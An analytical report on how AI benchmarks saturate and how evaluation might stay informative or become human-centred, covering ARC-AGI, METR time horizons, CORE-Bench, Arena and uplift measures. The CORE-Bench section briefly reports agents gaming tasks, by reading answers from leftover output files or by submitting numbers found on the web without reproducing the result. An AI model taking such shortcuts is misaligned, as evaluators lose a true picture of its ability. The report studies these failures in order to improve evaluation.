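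ARC Prize reported that o3 produced about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both the cheaper and the more expensive setting. The model made six attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the other. The additional attempts raised the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560 and the score by about 12 points.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, called o3's result surprising. Four years of progress in language models had added only five points, so past results gave no reason to expect a gain of 70 points within a year. The benchmark's designers had been right that making the same kind of model larger would not be enough. Chollet had predicted that the way forward was for a model to search among possible programs, but he meant code that a computer could test by running it on the example grids. The o3 model reasoned in ordinary language, which cannot be tested that way,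 and still did well.

The contrast between 5% and 75.7% exaggerates the effect of the new kind of model. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Other methods had also done far better than GPT-4o. Simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules could solve up to half the puzzles. Language models had plateaued only when they worked unaided. Kowatek reports that the researcher Jeremy Berman had already reached 53% by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, with a search procedure and a tool for running code.

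### ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and SimpleBench

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid format but used puzzles that were harder for AI. Before the benchmark's release in 2025, ARC Prize expected o3 to score under 30% and a smart person to score over 95%. In early 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 84.6%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* contrasts this with the model's score of under 50% on Humanity's Last Exam a week earlier.

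ARC-AGI-3 replaced the fixed puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting (Chollet, 2026). People could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models could identify what an action did but could not turn this into a plan. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 learned which action rotated a bucket and which dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should do one and then the other to copy the target picture.

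Later the same year, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this result depended on the scaffold. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, Astra's best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% came with a scaffold that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. At the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 35.2% with the standard scaffold and 96.7% with the other.

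With the more generous scaffold, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. This again surprised the designers, who had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games.

SimpleBench also started from a gap between people and models. It has over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with a trick in the wording. SimpleBench reports an average human score of 83.7% and says that this beats every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. But that claim is now struck out, as are the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's heading. These edits imply that a model has caught up.

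The claim was weak even before they crossed it out, because the human average comes from nine people and the gap of 1.8 points is smaller than the standard error of a score on 200 questions, about 2.7 points. SimpleBench may still be able to rank models, since scores in the eighties leave room for higher ones, but it no longer provides evidence that ordinary people are better at these questions.

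### How long the benchmarks lasted

| Benchmark | Released | Score at or near release | Best score found | Time to near-ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 92.4% | 39 months (to 90%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 73% at best (estimate) | 89.6% (2026) | About two years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | About 9% | 74.2%, with tools (late 2026) | Not reached |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | 97.0% (September 2026) | About two years |
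| SWE-Bench Pro | 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% (2026) | Discredited first |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Under 30% (forecast) | 84.6% (early 2026) | About one year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 99.9% (2026) | Under nine months |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that tests meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months. This is true of ARC-AGI-3, and each version of ARC-AGI has lasted less time than the one before. Humanity's Last Exam is an exception. A low starting score does not explain why it lasted longer, since ARC-AGI-3 started lower and fell much sooner.

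### What a change of paradigm does to a test

The effect of reasoning models varied widely between benchmarks. MMLU scores barely rose, from 88.7% for GPT-4o in September 2024 to 90.8% for GPT-5 a year later, because there was almost no room left for improvement. On ARC-AGI-1, leading models had all scored close to zero before reasoning models arrived. The benchmark then separated models very well for a few months, with GPT-4o at 5%, o1 at 32% and o3 at 75.7%. But o3's score was already close to the benchmark's ceiling, and ARC Prize described the benchmark as saturating when it announced the result.

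Results pooled from many benchmarks show a smaller jump than ARC-AGI-1 does. On the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, which puts models on a single scale, o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024. The leading model that June had scored 130.0. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year, so the difference was about a year's progress at the previous pace. The top score has since risen by 14 points a year. Reasoning therefore sped up progress in general, but the jump on ARC-AGI-1 was as large as it was because that test closely targeted one weakness of the older models.

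A benchmark can also become saturated when people change how they run a model. Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold, which leaves room to measure improvement, but the same model scores close to the maximum with the scaffold that preserves hidden reasoning. Whether the benchmark is nearly saturated therefore depends on which scaffold an evaluator considers fair.

Finally, a test's format may not suit a new kind of model, as with MedQA and agents. Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem. OpenAI's deep research agent could spend up to 30 minutes gathering information before it answered, so its score reflected skill at searching as well as knowledge. An agent with web access might also find a published question and its answer. The exam can still rank such agents, but it scores only their final answers. Agents get no credit for noticing that a source is unreliable or for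 asking the user to clarify a request, and both matter when an agent does research for someone.

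## How far automated tests can be kept informative

Human-centred evaluation would outlast automated testing only if researchers could not keep the tests useful as models improve. They can try to keep them useful by writing harder or newer questions, grading answers more finely, adopting scales with no fixed maximum, or measuring something other than accuracy.

### Harder and newer questions

When a benchmark saturates, a harder one can again show differences between the best models, as Humanity's Last Exam did after MMLU. But harder benchmarks also saturate. One speaker in Epoch AI's recorded discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says that even very good benchmarks last perhaps a year or two.

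Frequent replacement also makes progress hard to follow. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) examined 57 model cards (the documents published with new models) from seven developers. Only a third of the agent results in a card used the same benchmark, version and test set-up as the card for that developer's previous flagship model.

A stricter test can separate the best models but be too hard for most others. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests and lets researchers compare AI scores with those of human contestants. Dong and colleagues first counted a contest as passed if the agent did at least as well as the median contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40, and the ten best were statistically indistinguishable. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score split the ten best newer models into two groups. However, 89% of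 the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every contest, as did 73% of the later ones. A real successor to the benchmark would also include new tasks, which this experiment did not simulate.

Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly, so a model is less likely to have trained on the current set. Replacing questions does not make the test more sensitive, and LiveBench has stagnated despite regular updates.

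Adversarial construction addresses tests that accept wrong solutions. Researchers look for such solutions, then write stricter tests to reject them. A separate research project, SWE-ABS, ran stricter tests on the passing solutions of the 30 best agents on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where scores are lower than on Vals AI's leaderboard. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Dong and colleagues used the results to correct the leaderboard, which reduced the number of agents statistically level with the leader from 23 to five. But no agent was statistically distinguishable from the one ranked directly below it, before or after the correction.

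Evaluators who change a benchmark's questions can link the old and new versions by running only a few older models on the new questions. When Dong and colleagues divided ALE-Bench into an "old" half and a harder "new" half, rerunning three agents linked the halves almost as accurately as rerunning every old model, to within 1 to 3 points.

### Graded scores

Most agent benchmarks record only whether an agent passed. When a task produces a quantity, such as a running time, a pass/fail score discards information that could separate the best models. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, is to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new running time but records only whether it meets a threshold.

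Dong and colleagues propose scoring the quantity itself:

s = G × min( 3, max( 0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base) ) )

J is the agent's result, J_base is a baseline, and J_ref is the result of a strong reference solution, usually a human expert's. G is 1 if the output passes a validity check and 0 if it fails. Suppose an expert made a program four times faster. An agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times faster scores 2. The maximum score of 3, reached here at a 64-fold speed-up, prevents one extreme result from dominating the average.

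On ALE-Bench, this score separated the ten best models into three groups. The median-contestant rule had scored them equally on the same runs. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant, and pass/fail scoring did not measure by how much.

Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models. Pass/fail scoring could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one task that all three passed in every run, Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two typically made it 1.3 times faster. With only three runs per task, the results are better evidence about individual tasks than about which model is best overall.

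Graded scoring helps mainly when pass/fail scoring no longer separates the leaders. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass/fail results already separated the leaders, the graded score separated them slightly less well. Many tasks also have no quantity to grade. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples totalling 80 tasks from three other agent benchmarks. MedQA can't be graded this way either, because no answer can be better than the correct option.

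### METR's time horizon

The evaluation non-profit METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

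1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for the rest.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

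where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long agents work on them, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

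The time a task takes a person has no upper limit, so METR can add longer tasks without changing the unit. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that this let METR put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. The graph now extends to GPT-6 Astra. One automated measure has therefore kept its meaning from plain language models to agents. Supporters of the durability argument would expect this only of questions about people.

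However, METR still needs tasks long enough that the best agents fail them, and early in 2026 it was running out. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, a METR employee, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and called the suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

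Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have horizons of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a suite whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon would be saturated in a little over seven months.

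Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive and some of the experts will fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Changing the tasks can affect the doubling time more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR expanded its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

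Equal multiples of human time do not represent equal improvements either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon is more reliable for ranking two models than for measuring the gap between them.

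### Indices that join many benchmarks

A joined index, such as Epoch AI's capabilities index, combines results from many benchmarks. The scores of models that have taken both an older test and a newer one show how much harder the newer one is, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test. When one benchmark saturates, others can still distinguish the strongest models.

These indices still showed progress in late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, although it was unsure why. Joined indices and time horizons also show broadly similar past trends. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, progress on both became about twice as fast in early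 2024.

An index depends on its hardest benchmarks. If a model answered nearly every question on all of them correctly, the index could rank it above the other models but could not measure how far above. Its maintainers therefore need a supply of harder benchmarks, as everyone else does, though a few good ones at a time may be enough.

Combining benchmarks into a single index creates a further problem when models have different strengths. Suppose model A beats B on two of three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Whichever model the index ranks first, another model beats it on two of the three benchmarks. The index can still produce a ranking, but the result depends on how its designers weight the benchmarks.

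Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so a five-point gain could be a small improvement at one place on the scale and a very large one at another. Converting index scores into practical terms is therefore risky. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks were messier than METR's, so the comparison does not show that either measurement was wrong. But a business could not use the index to predict how long a task its own AI system could handle.

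### CORE-Bench after saturation

Researchers can keep a saturated benchmark and use it to measure something besides accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this with CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent has to reproduce a result from a published paper by running the paper's code.

Nadgir and colleagues began by checking whether high scores reflected real success. A language model searched the agents' logs for suspicious behaviour, and the researchers inspected what it flagged. They found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 with shortcuts. For instance, an agent could sometimes read the answer from an old output file without running the code. The researchers argue that these faults would have been hard to find earlier, because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

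CORE-Bench v1.1, a 39-task version made by correcting or removing the faulty tasks and adding ten new ones, was still saturated. The best agent scored 100%, and the paper's results table lists five more at 97.4%, one task fewer. The best agents were also statistically indistinguishable on a separate set of 19 tasks drawn mostly from other scientific fields, so the high scores did not depend on the original subjects. Both sets are small, however. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 97.4% on 39 tasks runs from 86.8% to 99.5%, so a longer test might detect real differences in accuracy.

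The leaders did differ in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run than GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, though both scored 97.4%. Dong and colleagues found similar differences on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where typical costs ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 per run among four agents with statistically equal accuracy. They warn that when agents share a scaffold, such gaps mostly reflect token prices and how much the model writes. The gaps still matter to buyers, but they are a poor measure of ability.

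To measure reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked them after every run how confident they were. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. They were less confident when more of their commands had failed, although failed commands did not predict a wrong answer. No agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance, but there were few wrong answers to test this on. The most accurate agent also gave the most consistent results from run to run. Consistency may saturate along with accuracy, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent.

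The choice of scaffold had a large effect on scores. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% with another, CORE-Agent. Equal scores could also hide different abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, but the two versions had different results on 12 of the 39 tasks.

The logs help explain why. In one task, GPT-5.4 running in CORE-Agent found that its links to the data were broken, searched the web for the paper's published results, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex, the same model hit a crash, worked out the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer. Across all the runs, agents that made a targeted repair succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents tried both,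 which suggests that it didn't arise only because agents rewrote code on harder tasks.

### What rankings can establish

Moritz Hardt's defence of benchmarks suggests another way to keep them useful, by trusting the order of the models and disregarding their scores. His best evidence is an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made the same size as the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models from scratch on ImageNot, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

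Quanta Magazine introduced its October 2026 interview with Hardt by saying that he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", and quoted him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". The abstract of his book, on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warns that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons between people and machines. That warning applies to time horizons, which express AI performance in hours of human work.

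The book's preface adds problems specific to language models, according to a summary on daily.dev. Nobody outside the developers knows what the models trained on, combining many tasks into one ranking is difficult, and models may come to surpass the people who evaluate them. Benchmarks also influence what developers build, which changes the models being measured.

ImageNot trained every model on the same data, so its result does not transfer easily to today's language models, which are each trained on different and mostly undisclosed data. Xiao and Cheng's finding that rankings barely changed when they reworded the questions is more relevant, although they tested older models and the reworded questions posed the same underlying problems.

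Agent rankings pose a further difficulty because they can depend on the scaffold. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning by almost 49 points on CORE-Bench v1.1. When each model ran in its own developer's scaffold, GPT-5.4 was one task ahead.

Rankings are also least stable among the leaders, where saturation is a problem. When Dong and colleagues corrected the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the results of the stricter tests, 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed changed places. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random reversed about as many pairs. Hardt's argument is a good reason to trust a benchmark that places one model far above another, but it doesn't help to rank models that the benchmark never separated.

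### What better tests leave out

How well these remedies work depends on why the scores converged. Graded scoring, better checking and more tasks can reveal differences between models that a coarse test misses. Harder tasks help when models have reached the ceiling, and new questions help when models have memorised the old ones. Narrow optimisation is harder to remedy, because developers can also train for the style of a new test. If models have mastered a task, researchers can compare their costs or test a different ability. Saturation alone therefore does not show that studies with people must replace automated tests, but it does mean that someone must keep revising the tests.

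METR's update shows that keeping tests informative may increasingly require human judges. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, but considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. Models have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but software can't check the answers. The human judges also only grade the work and do not use the model to get something done.

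The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's tasks, like those in most AI benchmarks, are self-contained and well defined, whereas real office work often involves other people and may be poorly defined. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their output as a whole rather than with automatic checks.

More realistic tasks could narrow that gap, but they would not show how a person responds to the system. In CORE-Bench, agents reported low confidence in answers that were usually right, but the benchmark could not show whether a researcher would waste hours rechecking those answers or learn to ignore the warnings, including the few that mattered. The cost of a run also could not include the time someone spends supervising it. Nadgir and colleagues treated the benefit to users as a separate question and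 ran a small randomised trial to study it.

Test-writers could replace the MedQA question about pain on urination every month, make it harder and record the cost of each answer, but the score would still not depend on whether a man with that symptom went to a doctor.

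## What counts as human-centred evaluation

An evaluation is human-centred if it measures at least one of three things: what people achieve with an AI system, how the interaction goes, and how using the system affects them. If a man asks a model for medical advice, for example, a researcher could check whether he gets the right care in time, whether the model draws out the information a doctor would need, or whether he gets into the habit of asking the model instead of his doctor.

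People also take part in many evaluations that measure nothing about them. They write exam questions, set the score to beat and grade answers. Whether an evaluation is human-centred depends on what it measures, not on how many people are involved.

### The history of the term

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divided safety evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a system produces false statements. Evaluating human interaction includes testing whether people believe those statements, which requires a study of people because belief depends on who uses the system and how it presents its answers. Evaluating systemic impact includes examining whether the false statements damage public trust in the news. Weidinger and colleagues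 surveyed the evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found few outside the capability layer.

*Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024), an early version of the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, adopted the term "human interaction evaluation" and gave it a working definition. Such an evaluation assesses how a person engages with a model, the outcome, or both. People must be the subjects of the evaluation, so someone who only writes test prompts or grades answers doesn't count. The paper also reviewed 21 safety studies of this kind. Most tested a single model or a single type of task, and most had people read AI output or chat freely rather than work on something with the model.

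In the revised version, Ibrahim and colleagues instead call an evaluation "interactive" if it follows a conversation over several turns or measures the effect on users over time. It no longer matters who takes part, so a test in which a program plays a realistic user can be interactive, while a study in which people judge single replies is static. They list three things to measure: changes in users' beliefs and feelings, what users do during and after the conversation, and the quality of what the user and the model produce together.

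The revised definition is useful for finding harms that appear only after many turns. The earlier one matters more for the claim that studying people will remain useful as models change, because that claim doesn't apply to a test that needs no people.

### HALIE

Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation (HALIE), the framework Lee and colleagues used in their 2022 study of GPT-3 and similar models, differs from ordinary benchmarks in three ways. It evaluates the process, such as the user's queries and edits, as well as the final output. It includes the user's own view as well as that of outside judges. Besides quality, it measures preference, such as whether people enjoyed the work. With two options on each of three dimensions, there are eight combinations, and an ordinary benchmark covers only the quality of the final output as judged by outsiders.

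In the 1,015 sessions that Lee and colleagues recorded, different measures sometimes favoured different models. People writing metaphors edited suggestions least when they came from TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. But they needed less time and fewer queries with Davinci, the version without that training. Crossword solvers found TextDavinci the most helpful, but it significantly raised their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and they did worse with it on another.

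Those models are long obsolete, but the crossword result is still a good reason not to rely on users' ratings alone to measure how much a system helped them.

### Uplift and complementarity

Even researchers who measure only what people achieve have to choose what to compare it with. Let H be the average score of people working alone, A the score of the AI working alone, and T the score of people working with the AI. Then

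uplift = T − H

complementarity = T − max(H, A)

Suppose people score 40 alone, the AI scores 90 alone, and together they score 70. Uplift is +30 because the people did much better with the AI than without it, and complementarity is −20 because the AI would have done better without the people.

The two quantities have a simple relationship:

complementarity = uplift − max(0, A − H)

They are equal when people are at least as good as the AI. Otherwise they differ by the AI's lead, which is 50 points in this example.

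*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments that one group of researchers ran with the same design. Participants saw the AI's prediction before they decided whether a hotel review was fake or which bird was in a picture.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40 | 90 | 70 | +30 | −20 |
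| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

If a study reported only uplift, the hotel reviews would look like the greater success. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, unlike people who are worse at the task than the AI.

Many researchers treat complementarity as a yes-or-no matter. According to *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a central definition counts a team as complementary if it makes smaller errors than either the person or the AI would alone. The size of the difference is more informative, since falling 4 points short of the better of the two is much less serious than falling 20 short.

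Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, classify each case by whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right. Their categories show where a loss comes from. The team's score differs from the AI's only when the final decision corrects an AI error or overturns a right answer, so

T − A = share of errors corrected − share of right answers overturned

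In the invented example, the AI gets 90 of 100 tasks right and the team gets 70. The team must have overturned at least 20 of the AI's right answers, or 30 if it also corrected all 10 of the AI's mistakes.

The maximum possible complementarity therefore falls as the AI improves, from 10 points with an AI that scores 90 out of 100 to 2 points with one that scores 98. The maximum uplift, 100 − H, depends only on how well people do alone. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people may correct a much stronger AI less and so miss some of the errors they could have caught.

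The uplift a study measures depends on which tools people in the comparison group can use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that this group keep web search and other ordinary tools, since taking these away would make the AI look more useful than it is. They also want a condition in which the AI works alone, partly to find out whether participants are just passing on its answers.

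Vaccaro, Song and colleagues study dangerous tasks, where high uplift is undesirable, and express uplift as a ratio, T/H. In the invented example the ratio is 1.75. Ratios and differences can rank results in opposite orders, because a rise from 2 to 10 is fivefold but only 8 points. If people can't do the task at all without AI, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. They treat that as a warning that the system has enabled someone to cause harm they couldn't cause before.

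The right quantity depends on whether the AI could do the job without the person. A company deciding whether to have staff check an AI's work needs to measure complementarity. Uplift makes more sense for the man at home, because a model can advise him to see a doctor but can't go in his place.

### People as yardsticks and judges

A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark without AI. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) notes that machine-learning researchers conventionally regard a problem as solved when an AI working alone beats this score. This comparison isn't human-centred, because nobody in it uses AI. METR's time horizons aren't human-centred either, although they rest on many hours of human work. A baseline can still supply H, one of the two scores a researcher needs to calculate uplift.

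Paid raters are a similar case. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues give the example of Google asking experts to judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts measured the models' accuracy, but nobody recorded what the experts could do with the answers.

Kopka and colleagues' study of medical advice was human-centred because it scored the participants' own decisions, but it wasn't an interaction study, since participants couldn't ask the model anything. HALIE leaves out people who only read and rate a model's output.

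### Voting leaderboards

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, invites visitors to chat with AI models, compare them and vote. Two anonymous models answer the same prompt, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance. A lead of 20 points means about 53%, a lead of 100 points 64%, and a lead of 400 points 91%.

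The scale has no fixed ceiling because only the differences between ratings matter. A new model that beats the current leader 64% of the time gets a rating 100 points higher, whatever the leader's rating is. On MedQA, by contrast, no model can score above 100%.

The top models can still have nearly equal ratings. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the weekly rankings, lists the top three text models in the first week of September at 1507, 1505 and 1504, and all of the top ten at 1492 or higher. By the formula, the first model would beat the tenth only about 52% of the time. With enough votes, Arena could establish that such a small lead is real, but few users would notice it. The ratings also depend on what voters can perceive. If voters can't tell which of two expert-level proofs is correct, they may choose almost at random, and the ratings will converge even if one model is much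 better at mathematics.

The ratings also reflect what users prefer rather than what models can do, as IT之家 points out. The two can differ widely, as when crossword players overrated TextDavinci. Lee and colleagues suspected that its fluent, confident mistakes had misled the players.

Developers have been able to distort the ratings by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a few favoured companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Ratings depend partly on luck, so the highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's quality. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points, more than six times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. Developers invest heavily in these comparisons. By June 2026,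 Arena's paid evaluation service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

Voting on model answers is a borderline case. Voters write their own prompts and judge the answers as users, but a vote measures only a small part of how the interaction went. It doesn't show whether the answer they chose helped them achieve anything or changed what they believed.

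### Simulated people

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues at MIT and other universities set out to measure AI's effects on people without any participants. They turn research findings into 809 measures of model behaviour, each labelled beneficial or harmful. One beneficial behaviour is guiding a student towards a solution instead of supplying it. Simulated users from varied backgrounds talk to the model, and another language model judges whether the measured behaviour occurred.

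The researchers ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, six for each combination of measure and model. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They were weakest at supporting users' own learning. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding harm and 15.9 points apart on being helpful, so the benchmark is far from saturated. However, the rankings changed with how the researchers weighted the measures.

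In 83.3% of cases, most of the experts who reviewed the conversation agreed with the AI judge. This supports the judge's labels, but it can't show that the behaviour had the expected effect on anyone. A model that gives hints instead of answers gets credit even if real students would lose patience and close the window. Although ImpactBench is about people, it therefore measures how models behave. Its results are evidence about people only to the extent that other studies have linked those behaviours to real effects and that the simulated users act like real ones.

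Researchers disagree about whether evaluations with simulated users count as human-centred. HALIE assumes a human user and excludes cases in which one model judges another. *AI should not be an imitation game*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page for a project on human–AI teams, allows simulated participants but warns that no widely trusted simulator exists yet.

### Evaluation as a way to steer AI

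Some researchers argue that evaluations should test teams of people and AI because benchmarks influence what developers build. They expect developers to build systems that replace people if benchmarks test AI working alone and reward it for beating people, and systems that help people if benchmarks test how well people do with AI. This argument would hold even if benchmarks never saturated.

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) makes the economic argument that AI that lets people do new things makes human work more valuable, while AI that copies what people already do makes workers easier to replace and weakens their bargaining power. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) applies this argument to evaluation and calls for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project at Stanford treats the team's result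 as a function of the computation and human time it uses, so evaluators can ask what one more minute of a person's time adds. The project's page lists rapid saturation among the weaknesses of existing benchmarks, but it does not argue that centaur evaluations would still work if the kind of model changed.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep benchmarks for quick screening, use simulated partners while developing a system, and save studies with real participants mainly for systems close to release. They suggest starting with software, comparing the results when programmers fix real problems alone, when they work with AI, and when the AI works alone.

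The obvious objection is that adding a person to the AI may lower the result, as it does by 20 points in the invented example. Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that teams of people and AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The losses came on tasks where the AI was stronger than the person, and there will be more of these tasks as models improve. Kulveit and colleagues answer six objections, including cost and differences between participants, but not this one.

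It isn't decisive. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the same body of research and found that most studies gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out showed somewhat better teamwork, though the difference was tentative. There are also positive results with language models. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with a language model's help scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working alone. A team evaluation that shows people making things worse is still useful to an employer.

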